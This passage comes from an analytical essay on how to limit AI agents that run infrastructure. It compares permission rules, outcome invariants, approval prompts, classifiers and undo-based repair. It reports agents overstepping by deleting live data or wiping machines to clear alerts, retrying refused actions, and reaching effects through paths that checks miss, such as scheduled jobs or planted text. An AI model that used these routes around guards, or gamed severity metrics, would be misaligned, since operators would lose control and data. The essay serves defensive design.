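The version guard in the table compares the record's current version with the version number that the runtime (the software around the model) saved when the agent read the record. ShiftGuard also tested a guard that takes this number from the model's proposal. On 3,456 proposals from three language models, that guard allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions, while the guard using the runtime's number allowed none.

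The leak occurs because models sometimes miscopy the version number. Suppose the model reads version 17 but writes 18 in its proposal. If a harmful change then moves the record to version 18, the numbers match and the guard permits the write. Phi-4-mini gave a wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions led to unsafe writes. The Qwen and Gemma models copied the number more accurately and stayed at or below 1.1%.

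Kekatos and colleagues found a related weakness in rules that check where data came from, for instance whether a payee's details appeared earlier in a trusted source. By planting a single line of text, an attacker could defeat a simple version of this check in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying the data to the actual lookup that produced it fixed the weakness. In both studies, the guard failed when it relied on evidence that the model or an attacker could write.

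Zheng and colleagues also examined how often models retry a harmful action after a guard refuses it. When the refusal message said only that the version had changed, and the model got a possibly outdated copy of the data, it retried 48.2% of the time. Providing current data reduced this to 26.6%. The rate fell to 5.2% when the message also explained that a condition had failed, and to 1.6% when it named the condition. Clear refusals reduce retries, but the guard still has to stop any that occur.

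The tests mainly used small models that run on local hardware, although two models with around 30 billion parameters gave similar results in the simulator. The races were scripted or synthetic, and the same team developed the guards and the checker for the same set of tasks. All the guards test the state of the system in some form, so the study doesn't compare permission limits with outcome limits.

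### Conditions nobody wrote down

The predicate guard's perfect safety score applies only to the conditions its authors had written down. Zheng and colleagues then staged five hazards outside those conditions:

| Change before the agent's write | Did it alter the record the agent was changing? |
|---|---|
| The approval for a role expires | yes |
| Somebody promotes a newer snapshot | yes |
| Another program starts replacing the same credential | yes |
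| A job starts using a file marked for deletion | no |
| The pool's quota for extra workers runs out | no |

The predicate guard allowed all five in every trial. The epoch and version guards blocked the first three because they refuse whenever the record has changed. They can catch hazards that nobody foresaw, which partly makes up for the safe work they block. A broker could combine the two methods by checking the known conditions and asking the agent to look again if an unfamiliar field has changed, but the study doesn't test this.

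All three guards missed the last two hazards because the new use of the file and the exhausted quota are recorded in other tables. Zheng and colleagues tried to repair the file-deletion rule by adding a condition that nothing uses the file. This worked when the new use was already on record, but it failed in all 100 trials in which the deletion overlapped with the addition of a new use, because the deletion could check an older snapshot of the database. The repair worked fully only when the deleting program and the program adding a use both had to lock the file's record first. The lock raised the median deletion time from 2.1 to 2.3 milliseconds.

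The experimenters also deleted conditions from the predicate guard. Without the authorization condition, the guard missed every harmful policy change. Removing the data integrity condition had no effect, because the check for duplicate actions caught the same cases. But when they removed both the data integrity condition and the duplicate check, the guard allowed repeats of partly completed operations that either one alone would have stopped. A team that tests rules by removing them one at a time could therefore conclude that two rules are both unnecessary when it needs at least one of them.

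### Can a model predict the missing harms?

If people can't list every bad outcome, a language model might predict the consequences of each action instead. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models on office-style digital workflows and simulated household tasks. In one setting, the agent could ask a second model for a prediction but was free to ignore it. In another, the second model checked every relevant action, and a gate blocked those the second model predicted to be unsafe.

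Optional advice had little consistent effect. On the digital tasks, it lowered the safety scores of two models by 1.9 and 3.4 points and raised those of the other two by 0.6 and 2.6. The mandatory gate raised all four scores by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but three models completed less of their work, and the gate used about six times as many tokens. On the household tasks, the share completed with confirmed safety rose for one model and fell for three.

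The predictions themselves probably didn't cause the improvement. With Qwen3.5-27B, replacing their content with irrelevant text raised the safety score by another 3.5 points and cut task completion by 10.5 points. Inverting the predictions produced a safety score of 90.1 out of 100 but a completion score of only 13.7. Much of the benefit may come from blocking and interrupting the agent.

The predictions were also weakest for risks beyond the next action, where an outcome limit would need them most. Several models missed many more of these risks, though their overall accuracy stayed fairly high because most actions are safe. Zhao and colleagues then ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment to see its actual effect, but unsafe outcomes still occurred later in the tasks. None of the tasks involved live infrastructure, where simple arithmetic can sometimes replace a language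 model's prediction, as it does for server capacity. But the results give little reason to think that a predictor can make up for missing rules.

### Actions that never reach the check

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, including direct web requests like the one at PocketOS. It compares how eight arrangements cover them, from no control to checks in the operating system. A gateway in front of remote tool servers reliably checks one path, and an agent program's own permission system checks five. A check in the kernel, the core of the operating system, could cover 13.

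Five paths avoid every check outside the kernel, so adding more of those checks doesn't cover them. They include direct file operations inside the agent program, background processes that continue after a tool call ends, and jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler. Scheduled jobs are an obvious risk for an operations agent, because a broker might approve the command that creates a job but never check the server restarts that the job performs every night.

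Toyoda and colleagues tested the arrangements with 15 actions and used a separate kernel sensor to record what happened. The actions covered only four of the 15 paths, so the rest of the comparison relies on analysis instead of tests. A gateway combined with the agent's own permissions checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which included writing files and opening network connections. The kernel control ActPlane checked seven actions and missed eight, including every tool call. A kernel check also detects only low-level events, such as a program opening a file, and can't easily determine that the program is about to remove a server from a pool.

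These controls all operate on the agent's side. A check in the service that carries out the change, where Google put its protections, works whichever path the agent takes, as long as all of the service's interfaces enforce it. Some Kubernetes interfaces don't enforce disruption budgets, so the protection these budgets provide depends partly on whether cluster managers follow Kubernetes' advice to use tools that request evictions.

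### How limits age

Permissions tend to accumulate because an unused permission causes no errors, so it may remain for years after the migration or emergency that justified it. An attacker who steals the agent's credentials can still use that permission, and the agent can still use it by mistake.

A role can also come to permit more without anyone editing it. Kubernetes lets administrators write an asterisk in a role to match every type of resource. Trend Micro warns that such a role may also give access to types added later by a new version of Kubernetes or an organization's own extensions. Suppose an agent's role uses an asterisk to let it delete anything in the web team's namespace, and the organization then installs backup software that stores its backups there as a new type of object. The agent can now delete the backups too.

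Short-lived credentials reduce this problem, but renewing them can fail during an outage. In the October 2025 incident, the AWS service that issues temporary credentials had errors for about the first hour and a half. Some machines in Redshift, Amazon's data warehouse, had credentials that expired without being renewed. Automation tried to replace those machines, but AWS couldn't launch new ones, so some customers' clusters stayed unavailable until the early hours of October 21. An operations agent could lose its access in the same way while repairing the fault that prevents renewal.

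Outcome limits become outdated when the service changes but the numbers in the limits stay the same. If the pool of twenty servers grows to sixty as traffic triples, a minimum of 18 would let an agent remove 42 servers, though the service now needs 54 to keep 20% headroom. A rule that calculates the minimum from the current load avoids this problem, but it still depends on an assumed capacity for each server. If a new release cuts that capacity from 100 requests a second to 80, the old formula still allows 18 servers at a load of 1,500 requests a second and shows 20% headroom. Those servers can now handle only 1,440 requests a second, so the service is overloaded.

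## How much work does each make for the people who run the system?

When a new release reduces each server's capacity, somebody has to notice and correct the formula. This upkeep is one of four kinds of work for operators, along with writing the rules, approving exceptions and explaining refusals. There are far more measurements for permission limits than for outcome limits, but most come from coding agents and ordinary cloud accounts, so they are only indirect evidence about agents that operate infrastructure.

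### Writing the rules

Cloud permissions are very narrow, and Microsoft's 2023 *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* counts more than 40,000 of them across the main cloud platforms. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) measured how well developers chose permissions for 789 open-source applications on AWS Lambda, a service that runs small functions on demand. Their software identified the cloud services called in each function's source code, then compared the permissions those calls need with the permissions the developers had granted.

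The average application held about 419 permissions and needed fewer than two, although slightly more than half of the applications had no excess at all. The worst cases used wildcards, which grant a whole family of permissions in one line. One wildcard for S3, for example, grants all 106 of its actions. Policies written separately for each function granted 3.6 times the permissions needed, while policies shared by a whole application granted 96 times the permissions needed. Developers can therefore get much tighter limits by writing more rules, but many don't write them.

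This is partly because it's hard to find out which permissions a call needs. Yeboah-Duako and Datta had to combine six methods of extracting this information from AWS's software and documentation. Their program could then work out a minimal policy automatically, because a function's code shows its calls in advance, which an operations agent's code does not.

Microsoft's report also found that identities use only 1% of the permissions granted to them. A 2026 study by Cyera and Oso, covering 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions, found that 96% of permissions went unused (Cyera, *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused*) over 90 days (Oso, *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*). All three companies sell security products, and the 2026 study concerns employees' access rather than infrastructure roles. An unused permission may also still be necessary. For example, the permission to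 restore a database would count as unused if no database had needed restoring in those 90 days.

Writing outcome limits takes a different kind of knowledge from writing permissions. To require 18 healthy servers, whoever writes the limit has to know how many requests each server can handle, how the load varies and what clients do when a request fails. Usually only the team that runs the service knows all this. A central security team could write the agent's permissions from the cloud provider's list of permissions and a description of the task, but it couldn't work out how many healthy servers to require.

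A company can write some outcome rules without knowing the details of each service. Railway's rule that deleted volumes stay recoverable for two days applies to every customer, whatever they store. A company could start with general rules like this and ask each service's team only for the numbers that depend on the service.

An outcome rule can also cover many callers. In Google's system, a program that moves traffic out of a data center first checks the available capacity and the global rate limits. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, the checks are the same whether a person or an agent sent the request, so a new agent needs no new capacity rule. Operators still have to connect the checker to every interface that can change the service, as when AWS audited its other tools after the S3 outage.

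### Counting rules by task and by service

Suppose a company has m kinds of agent task and n services to protect. If each kind of task needs a permission rules and each service needs b invariants, then

permission rules = a × m

invariants = b × n

With four rules per task and five invariants per service, the totals are:

| Kinds of task | Services | Permission rules | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|
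| 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| 25 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 20 | 800 | 100 |
| 10 | 300 | 40 | 1,500 |

For 20 services, the two totals are equal at 25 kinds of task. Each additional kind of task adds four permission rules and no invariants. Outcome limits are therefore less work for an agent that does many kinds of task on a fairly stable set of services. For an agent that does ten simple kinds of task across 300 services, permissions are much less work.

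The first formula holds only if one set of permissions per task works for every service, with only the service's name filled in. If the permissions differ between services, the formula becomes a × m × n, and 25 tasks on 20 services need 2,000 rules instead of 100. The second formula leaves out dependencies between services. Twenty services form 190 pairs, and any pair that shares a database or a network link might need its own invariant. The checker may also need a description of how each kind of command affects each service. With six kinds of command and 20 services, that's up to 120 more descriptions to write and test.

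Some rules take more work than others. Adding a permission can take one line, whereas choosing a minimum capacity may require a load test. A company that adopts outcome limits still has to write some permissions, such as the one that protects customers' passwords.

### Approving exceptions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user before running most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When Claude Code presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time.

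Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. An experiment in the August post gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code for a coding study, and partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer with a live service. Anthropic also published the experiment to support a change to its own product.

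Academic studies support this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so knowing the danger doesn't seem to be enough to make people check each action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking.

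Prompts can also lead people to grant much broader permissions than they would have chosen at the start. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule exempting some shell commands from these checks. The rules often covered an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working, so these choices are not reliable evidence of trust.

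Writing the rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had requested. One group was asked to approve each action separately. Another group first wrote a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

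These people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They saw fewer prompts than the first group (10.9 versus 18), but once Yan counted the time spent writing the rules, the total time saved was small enough to be due to chance. They also blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the first group. Operations engineers might well write firmer rules, but they too could choose "ask" when unsure.

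### Replacing the prompts

Anthropic has tried two replacements. The first was a sandbox, which lets the agent run commands without asking, as long as it changes files only in its working directory and contacts only approved servers. In Anthropic's internal use, this cut prompts by 84%. The sandbox is still a permission limit, but its owner sets a few broad boundaries instead of judging each command. Anthropic calls it safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires wider network access breaks the isolation. An operations agent does nearly all its work on other machines over a network, so a sandbox would probably eliminate a much smaller share of its prompts.

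The second replacement, auto mode, uses a language model to decide whether an action is dangerous or goes beyond what the user authorised. In Anthropic's March tests, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In the August experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers.

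A wrongful block usually makes little work for operators, because the agent receives the reason and tries something else. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. But the classifier can't replace an outcome limit. As Anthropic described it in March, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' results. It could flag deleting a whole pool as drastic, but without the current load it couldn't determine that removing a third server would leave too little capacity.

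One of Anthropic's internal cases resembles operations work. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods and queued deletions that would have removed hundreds of processors from training jobs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its other data doesn't show how well they would do that. A bad code edit is often easy to reverse, but a bad change to a live service affects customers immediately, so on-call engineers may read prompts more carefully. They may also read them less carefully because they are in a hurry.

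An outcome limit needs an exception only when an action would cross it, so routine safe repairs should produce no prompts. Perot and Schulman, at Google, describe exceptions to SRSly's constraints as overrides for specific equipment, a kind of operation, or both. An override can also make the rules stricter, for example to prevent extra disruptions during a demonstration. Each override has a maximum duration, which keeps a temporary exception from becoming permanent, as broad permissions often do.

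Perot and Schulman don't report how often engineers use overrides, which would depend heavily on how well the constraints fit. Engineers who had to override a fixed minimum every night, when the load is low, would soon stop reading the warnings. Google's newer checker for agents could also bring back fatigue, because it sends an engineer a request for approval when it detects an elevated risk.

### Keeping the rules current

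Operators usually maintain permissions by removing those that nobody uses. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) recommends regular reviews with AWS's Access Analyzer, which shows when an identity last used its permissions and can generate a narrower policy from recent activity. The guide warns that this policy may be too strict. That's a serious drawback for incident response, because recent activity is least likely to include the permissions needed for rare repairs.

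Reviews also have to cover changes made by the cloud provider. Yeboah-Duako and Datta point out that when a provider splits a permission into finer ones, old policies become broader than necessary until somebody rewrites them. In December 2021, AWS mistakenly added the right to read stored objects to a ready-made policy that was supposed to let its support service see only descriptions of customers' data, and removed it soon after.

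Parkinson and colleagues would have software propose changes to an agent's permanent permissions. If the agent has borrowed the same permission in a large enough share of its recent tasks, the software proposes making it permanent. It also proposes removing permanent permissions that have gone unused. The agent's owner no longer has to search through logs but must still decide on each proposal, and a series of individually reasonable additions could leave the agent with far too much access.

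SRSly has fewer places to update, but a bad update can do more harm. A faulty constraint could block maintenance for many programs at once, or stop protecting all of them. Perot and Schulman therefore list several safeguards for the configuration itself:

- Regression tests check that the configuration still maps requests to the right constraints.
- Internal sanity checks look for implausible settings or behavior.
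- Google splits the service into shards and rolls out changes slowly, so that a mistake shouldn't reach everything at once.
- A "Big Red Button" provides an emergency stop.

A company that builds its own outcome checker has another production service to test, release and fix. A team that relies on Kubernetes' quotas and disruption budgets avoids most of this work because the checks are already part of the control plane, but it can only set simpler rules.

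Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google argue that engineers should move from responding directly to incidents to defining guardrails, preparing the data for testing agents, and governing what agents do. They call attempts to preserve manual skills that don't scale "counterproductive". This is the company's position in a paper that presents its own products, not a measured result. Engineers learn much of what they need to write good invariants by handling incidents. Google also still expects people to take over unfamiliar incidents, so they would have less practice when they face the hardest failures.

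### Explaining refusals during an incident

Suppose the broker blocks an agent from restoring a database because of a permission limit. The message may show which permission is missing, but not whether the gap is in the agent's role, the engineer's authority, the task policy or the database owner's rules. The on-call engineer has to find out, and may then have to wake someone who is allowed to fix it.

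An outcome limit on the pool of twenty servers could instead report that the removal would leave 17 healthy servers and the minimum is 18. An engineer can understand this at once, but still has to decide whether the count is right. It may be low because another agent just took a server out, or because the health checks are wrong, as they were during AWS's outage in October 2025. If the count is right, overriding the limit could make an outage worse.

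The engineer may also have to approve the repair on the spot, often with too little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on one line. Prompts that showed a command but not its effect on files contributed to 31 of the damage reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Google's required dry runs would let a prompt include the predicted result, and *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether the user can undo the action. Parkinson and colleagues add that the explanation should come from facts recorded by the system that issues credentials, because an attacker may have influenced the agent's own explanation.

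After a refusal, agents tend to look for another way to finish the task, and may have tried several other repairs by the time the engineer reads the message. When Google's AI Operator can't find the cause, or a repair falls outside its limits, it posts its whole investigation to the incident page and hands over to an engineer. Google's engineers can also press a "Red Button" that pauses all agents' changes in progress and blocks new ones, which gives them time to work out what the agents have already done.

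## Can either be written before the work is known?

People have to write an agent's limits long before they know what will break. That is manageable for routine upgrades, which follow the same steps each time. It is much harder for open-ended work such as incident response, where nobody knows at the start which steps the work will take or what permissions those steps will need.

### What an alert leaves open

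*AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair that took 19 minutes from alert to recovery. In a test copy of a hotel-booking service, programs kept crashing and their databases did not start. The agents listed the failing pods, then looked at the databases' storage claims, which are requests to Kubernetes for a disk. The claims were stuck because the experimenters had deleted the storage class, the object that defines how Kubernetes supplies disks. The agents recreated the storage class, deleted the stuck claims, restarted the programs and checked that all twelve pods were running.

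The right permissions depended on facts that the agents discovered only halfway through the work. Someone writing permissions from the alert would probably have confined the agents to the hotel service's namespace, which would have blocked the repair because a storage class belongs to the whole cluster. The risk of the deletion also depended on the claim's state. Deleting a claim is harmless while it is still waiting for a disk, but can destroy the data on the disk once it has one.

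SREGym, a benchmark by Clark and colleagues, contains many faults whose symptoms give little hint of the repair. So does the newer *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), whose twelve tasks for agents range from restoring a machine's power to reconciling the identities of servers.

| What the agent sees first | What is wrong | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| An application reports errors | A disk sometimes fails to read | Hardware |
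| Requests keep timing out after a brief processor overload | A 50-millisecond timeout and 30 retries sustain the overload | Application settings, combined with heavy load |
| User requests fail and a monitoring program won't start | A wrong port number and an unrelated scheduling error | Two separate services |
| Clients can't fetch data from a data-sharing network | A rebuilt server's new identity doesn't match the registry | A registry that other servers rely on |
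| A storage pool is degraded | Its data-placement settings are wrong, and a hidden setting also slows recovery | The storage system's configuration |

The agent itself may not find out which permissions it needs. Clark and colleagues ran the failing-disk problem three times with STRATUS, a research system for repairing cloud services, and three times with Claude Code. In every run, the agent blamed the application's error handling and did not propose checking the disk. All the agents they tested tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause. An agent that requests permissions as it works will therefore sometimes confidently request the wrong ones.

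There are far too many possible incidents to list. SREGym has 47 kinds of fault and 139 services they might apply to, which gives 3,623 workable combinations. These form more than 6.5 million pairs, although some of those pairs couldn't occur.

The commands used in repairs are much less varied. Between 39% and 41% of STRATUS's changes used the patch command, which edits an existing Kubernetes object. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, most often restarted deployments. An operator could easily list these commands in advance, but permission to patch a deployment covers almost everything about how the deployed program runs. It is harder to list which objects the agent may change and how.

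Repairs also involve trial and error, so a useful limit has to tolerate some failed attempts. When Clark and colleagues' agents misdiagnosed a failure, they still repaired it in 22% to 62% of cases, sometimes by recognising a familiar symptom and sometimes by noticing that the failure persisted and trying something else. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and no distracting faults, STRATUS averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a right one.

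### Can the owner list the bad states instead?

The argument for outcome limits in this setting has two premises. Nobody can list the actions an unknown incident will require, but the system's owner can list the states that would be unacceptable in any incident. If both are true, the owner should write down those states and leave the actions open. The benchmarks support the first premise well. The second is only partly true, because people recognise some bad states only after seeing them.

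Gao and colleagues gave agents full administrator access and tested the state in which they left the system. They ran each of 18 pairings of an agent program and a model three times on each task. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, and only 38.9% of those on whether the agent had cleaned up. All the cleanup checks came from two tasks, so that last figure is weak evidence about agents in general. The durability failures are more worrying for an outcome limit, because an agent can correct a network setting in the running system without saving it. The system then meets every condition on its current state until the next restart.

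In one task with a less obvious trap, the agent had to recover a damaged SQLite database whose latest changes were in a write-ahead log, a separate file that holds changes before the database merges them into its main file. Just opening the database could start that merge and discard the evidence needed for recovery. In 13 of the 18 pairings, at least one run made this mistake. A permission to inspect the database would have allowed the mistake. An outcome limit would have prevented it only if somebody had already thought to require that the log remain intact and had known that opening the database could alter it.

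Another task reproduces the mismatched identity in the table above, a real incident at a university computing center. It has fifteen checks, including whether the agent closed the incident record. Some agents corrected the identity but left another server unreachable. An owner could have written a rule against that beforehand, because "a repair must not cut off a server that was reachable" makes sense for almost any incident. Owners could also write rules in advance to protect customer data and backups. A rule about one system's registry or incident record is much more likely to come from someone who has already dealt with the problem.

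An owner can list many of the broad harms in advance but has to learn many of the specific ones from experience. Outcome limits still have an advantage for unfamiliar work, since a broad rule about data loss applies to repairs that nobody has thought of, but they don't cover every unfamiliar harm.

### When the system has already broken the rule

When the agent starts work on an incident, the system is usually already outside G, the set of acceptable states. Suppose six of the twenty web servers have crashed, and the load is 1,500 requests a second. The service needs 18 healthy servers and has 14.

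A broker that applied the outcome test literally would refuse to start even one more server, because 15 is still fewer than 18. A more lenient broker would refuse only actions that take the system out of G:

refuse the action if s is in G and T(s, action) is not.

Since s is already outside G, this never refuses anything. The agent could shut down the remaining 14 servers.

A relative rule avoids both problems by comparing the new state with the current one. It allows the agent to start a fifteenth server but not to stop one of the fourteen. But if the broker applies it to every step, it also blocks repairs that must temporarily make things worse. Suppose rebooting a faulty network switch would disconnect four more servers for a minute, then restore them along with three of the crashed ones. The number of healthy servers would go from 14 to 10 to 17.

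| Rule | Start one server (14 → 15) | Stop two servers (14 → 12) | Reboot the switch (14 → 10 → 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every result must have 18 | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Don't drop below 18 from 18 or more | allows | allows | allows |
| No step may reduce the number | allows | refuses | refuses |
| The whole repair may not reduce the number | allows | refuses | allows |

Only the last rule gives the sensible answer in all three cases. But the broker can't verify beforehand that the switch will come back, so it has to let the repair start, check the result, and have a way to undo the repair.

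### Transactional no-regression

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a formal rule called transactional no-regression. The system uses separate agents to detect failures, diagnose them, repair them and undo failed repairs. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access. The repair agent groups its commands into transactions, a database term for a series of steps that either all take effect or are all reversed.

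To decide whether a repair has made things worse, STRATUS needs a single number for how bad a state is. Chen and colleagues define the severity of state s as

μ(s) = w₁ × A + w₂ × V + w₃ × L,

where A is the number of active alerts, V is the number of broken service-level agreements (promises to customers about speed or availability), and L is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers. If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite.

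A transaction consists of at most K commands, with K set to 20. The repair agent records the state before the first command, runs the commands in order, and measures the severity again after the last one. If the severity is no higher than before, and the system hasn't crashed, the repair stands. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state. In symbols, STRATUS keeps the result if

μ(state after) ≤ μ(state before).

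The guarantee is that no state between transactions is ever worse than the one in which STRATUS found the system. It rests on three assumptions:

- Only one agent at a time may change the system. A lock enforces this, although any number of agents can read while nobody is writing.
- Undo restores the earlier state exactly.
- Every transaction has a limited length.

The proof goes one step at a time. Call the severity at the start b. The first state's severity is at most b, so suppose the current state's is too. If the agent only reads, the state doesn't change. If a transaction succeeds, the rule ensures that the severity hasn't risen. If a transaction fails, undo restores the state from before the transaction. In all three cases the next state's severity is also at most b, so the guarantee holds for every later state.

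Chen and colleagues argue that the guarantee makes recovery more achievable, because the agent can try ambitious repairs without making the problem worse. Like any safety property, the guarantee doesn't ensure recovery.

### One repair, undone and tried again

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent tries to replace a faulty version of a program. Suppose the service should have three copies and the severity is 15. The agent stops all the copies, switches to another version, and starts three copies again. Before each change, it saves the old value on a stack, a list whose latest entry is removed first.

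| Command | Saved value |
|---|---|
| Set the number of copies to 0 | copies = 3 |
| Switch from version A to version B | version = A |
| Set the number of copies to 3 | copies = 0 |

Version B is also bad. The severity climbs to 24 and then to 30, which is more than 15, so the repair agent abandons the transaction. The undo agent works through the stack from the bottom row up. It sets the number of copies to 0, returns to version A, and sets the number of copies to 3. The severity is 15 again, and the repair agent can try something else. If a second attempt uses a good version, the severity might rise from 15 to 22 and then fall to 11, and STRATUS keeps that result.

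A rule that checked every step would have stopped both repair attempts at the first command, because stopping all the copies makes matters worse. The transaction allows the good repair and reverses the bad one.

Chen and colleagues leave the intermediate states out of the guarantee because other agents don't see them, but a customer who tries to book a hotel while the service has no copies will notice. The limit of 20 commands caps the number of steps that can go wrong before STRATUS checks the result, but not the harm those steps can do or, by itself, the time they take.

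### How much the guarantee covers

The assumption about writers can fail because the lock binds only STRATUS's own agents, so an engineer or Kubernetes' autoscaler can still change the system. Suppose the autoscaler raises a service from three copies to six during a repair because traffic is growing. If the repair fails, an exact undo returns the service to three copies, which may overload it. The proof also assumes that the state doesn't change while agents only read it, but during a real incident the load can rise and more machines can fail. The severity can then go above b even if STRATUS does nothing wrong.

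Exact undo is realistic for much of what Kubernetes stores, because Kubernetes keeps a description of the desired state and continually adjusts the system to match it. STRATUS can save the old description and restore it, but this doesn't work for every kind of change. Vanlightly points out in *Remediation* that deleting a production server that holds customer data may be irreversible if nobody has a backup. To make agents' actions reversible, he suggests techniques from databases and file systems that somebody has to set up before the incident, such as keeping old versions of data, recording each operation before applying it, and keeping read-only backups.

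STRATUS uses permissions to limit irreversible commands. It bars its agents from deleting a namespace, and it can turn a file deletion into a move to a backup disk. The guarantee depends on these restrictions because the severity formula doesn't count lost data. An agent could reduce the severity by deleting a damaged database and clearing the alerts about it. In Gao and colleagues' tests, agents took shortcuts of this kind. One deleted a database replica's live data, and another wiped a machine to make it rejoin its group.

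Another weakness of the formula is that it adds different harms together. If all three weights are 1, a repair that clears three alerts but breaks two more promises to customers counts as an improvement. An owner could avoid this by requiring that none of the three counts rise, but that rule would also reject repairs that are worth a small increase in one count. The agent must also be unable to edit the alerts, or it could lower the calculated severity by switching them off.

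Undo may also work less well in practice than in the proof. Yang and colleagues, who built a competing system and so had an interest in finding faults, say that in their tests STRATUS sometimes attempted repairs too early and corrupted the system's state. They don't say how often this happened, but the guarantee was supposed to rule out such lasting damage.

### Does undo help agents make repairs?

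Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on the repair problems in two benchmarks of simulated cloud failures, AIOpsLab and ITBench. They also tested a version without undo, in which each new attempt started from the state the last one left, and a version limited to one attempt. All the results below use GPT-4o.

| Share of problems repaired | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
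| Best earlier agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, retrying without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, one attempt | 15.4% | 11.1% |

STRATUS repaired 1.5 times as many problems as the best earlier agent on AIOpsLab and 5.4 times as many on ITBench. Undo seems to account for most of the gain on AIOpsLab. The first plan solved two problems, retrying without undo solved one more, and adding undo solved another six. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that failed repairs damage the system further, which makes each new attempt harder. STRATUS was slower, however, taking about 13 and a half minutes per problem, compared with under four for the earlier agent.

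Thirteen problems is a small sample, and the result is sensitive to settings. When the researchers raised the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 0 to 0.4, STRATUS's success rate fell to 46.2%, the same as the earlier agent's.

On ITBench, undo made no difference. In eight of the problems, restarting the affected pods removed the injected fault, because the program that caused the fault no longer recognised them. STRATUS could clear the alerts by restarting pods one at a time, which left little to undo. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting pods wouldn't fix a persistent misconfiguration or a broken machine. Measuring severity by alerts is also a problem here, since the alerts stopped without anyone correcting a real defect.

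Later models have caught up without undo. Yang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in AIOpsLab's simple reference agent, repaired 76.9% of the same thirteen problems. A better test of undo holds the model fixed. Clark and colleagues, several of whom also built STRATUS, ran STRATUS and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 34 problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench and 13 with new kinds of failure, such as failing disks and self-sustaining overloads. In half of the runs, they added noise (brief, harmless disturbances elsewhere in the system).

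| Share of runs that repaired the failure | STRATUS, quiet | STRATUS, noisy | Claude Code, quiet | Claude Code, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench | 83.3% | 68.6% | 71.6% | 73.5% |
| New kinds of failure | 59.0% | 30.8% | 74.4% | 76.9% |

STRATUS did better on the older problems in a quiet system, which Clark and colleagues attribute to undo and retry. It did worse in the other three conditions, and much worse on new failures with noise, the condition closest to open-ended work. Noise might make the severity test give the wrong result. If an unrelated pod crashes during a good repair, the number of alerts rises and STRATUS may reverse the repair. But this is only a guess, because the two agents differ in many other ways.

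None of these figures measures how well no-regression limits the damage from failed repairs, which is its main purpose. An agent with a lower success rate could still be safer if it always left the system as it found it when a repair failed.

### Emergency access

A company that relies on permission limits can prepare for unknown work by setting up emergency access, often called "break-glass" access. The agent normally holds a narrow role. During an incident, a person can unlock a much broader one for a limited time, and the system logs everything the agent does with it.

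The emergency role covers nearly everything, so nobody has to foresee the repair. But it also prevents very little while it lasts, when the system is fragile and people are in a hurry. If an agent holds the role, the company depends on the model's judgment, as it would depend on a human engineer's. The limits existed because the model's judgment is sometimes wrong. The log helps people work out how a bad deletion happened, but it doesn't restore the data.

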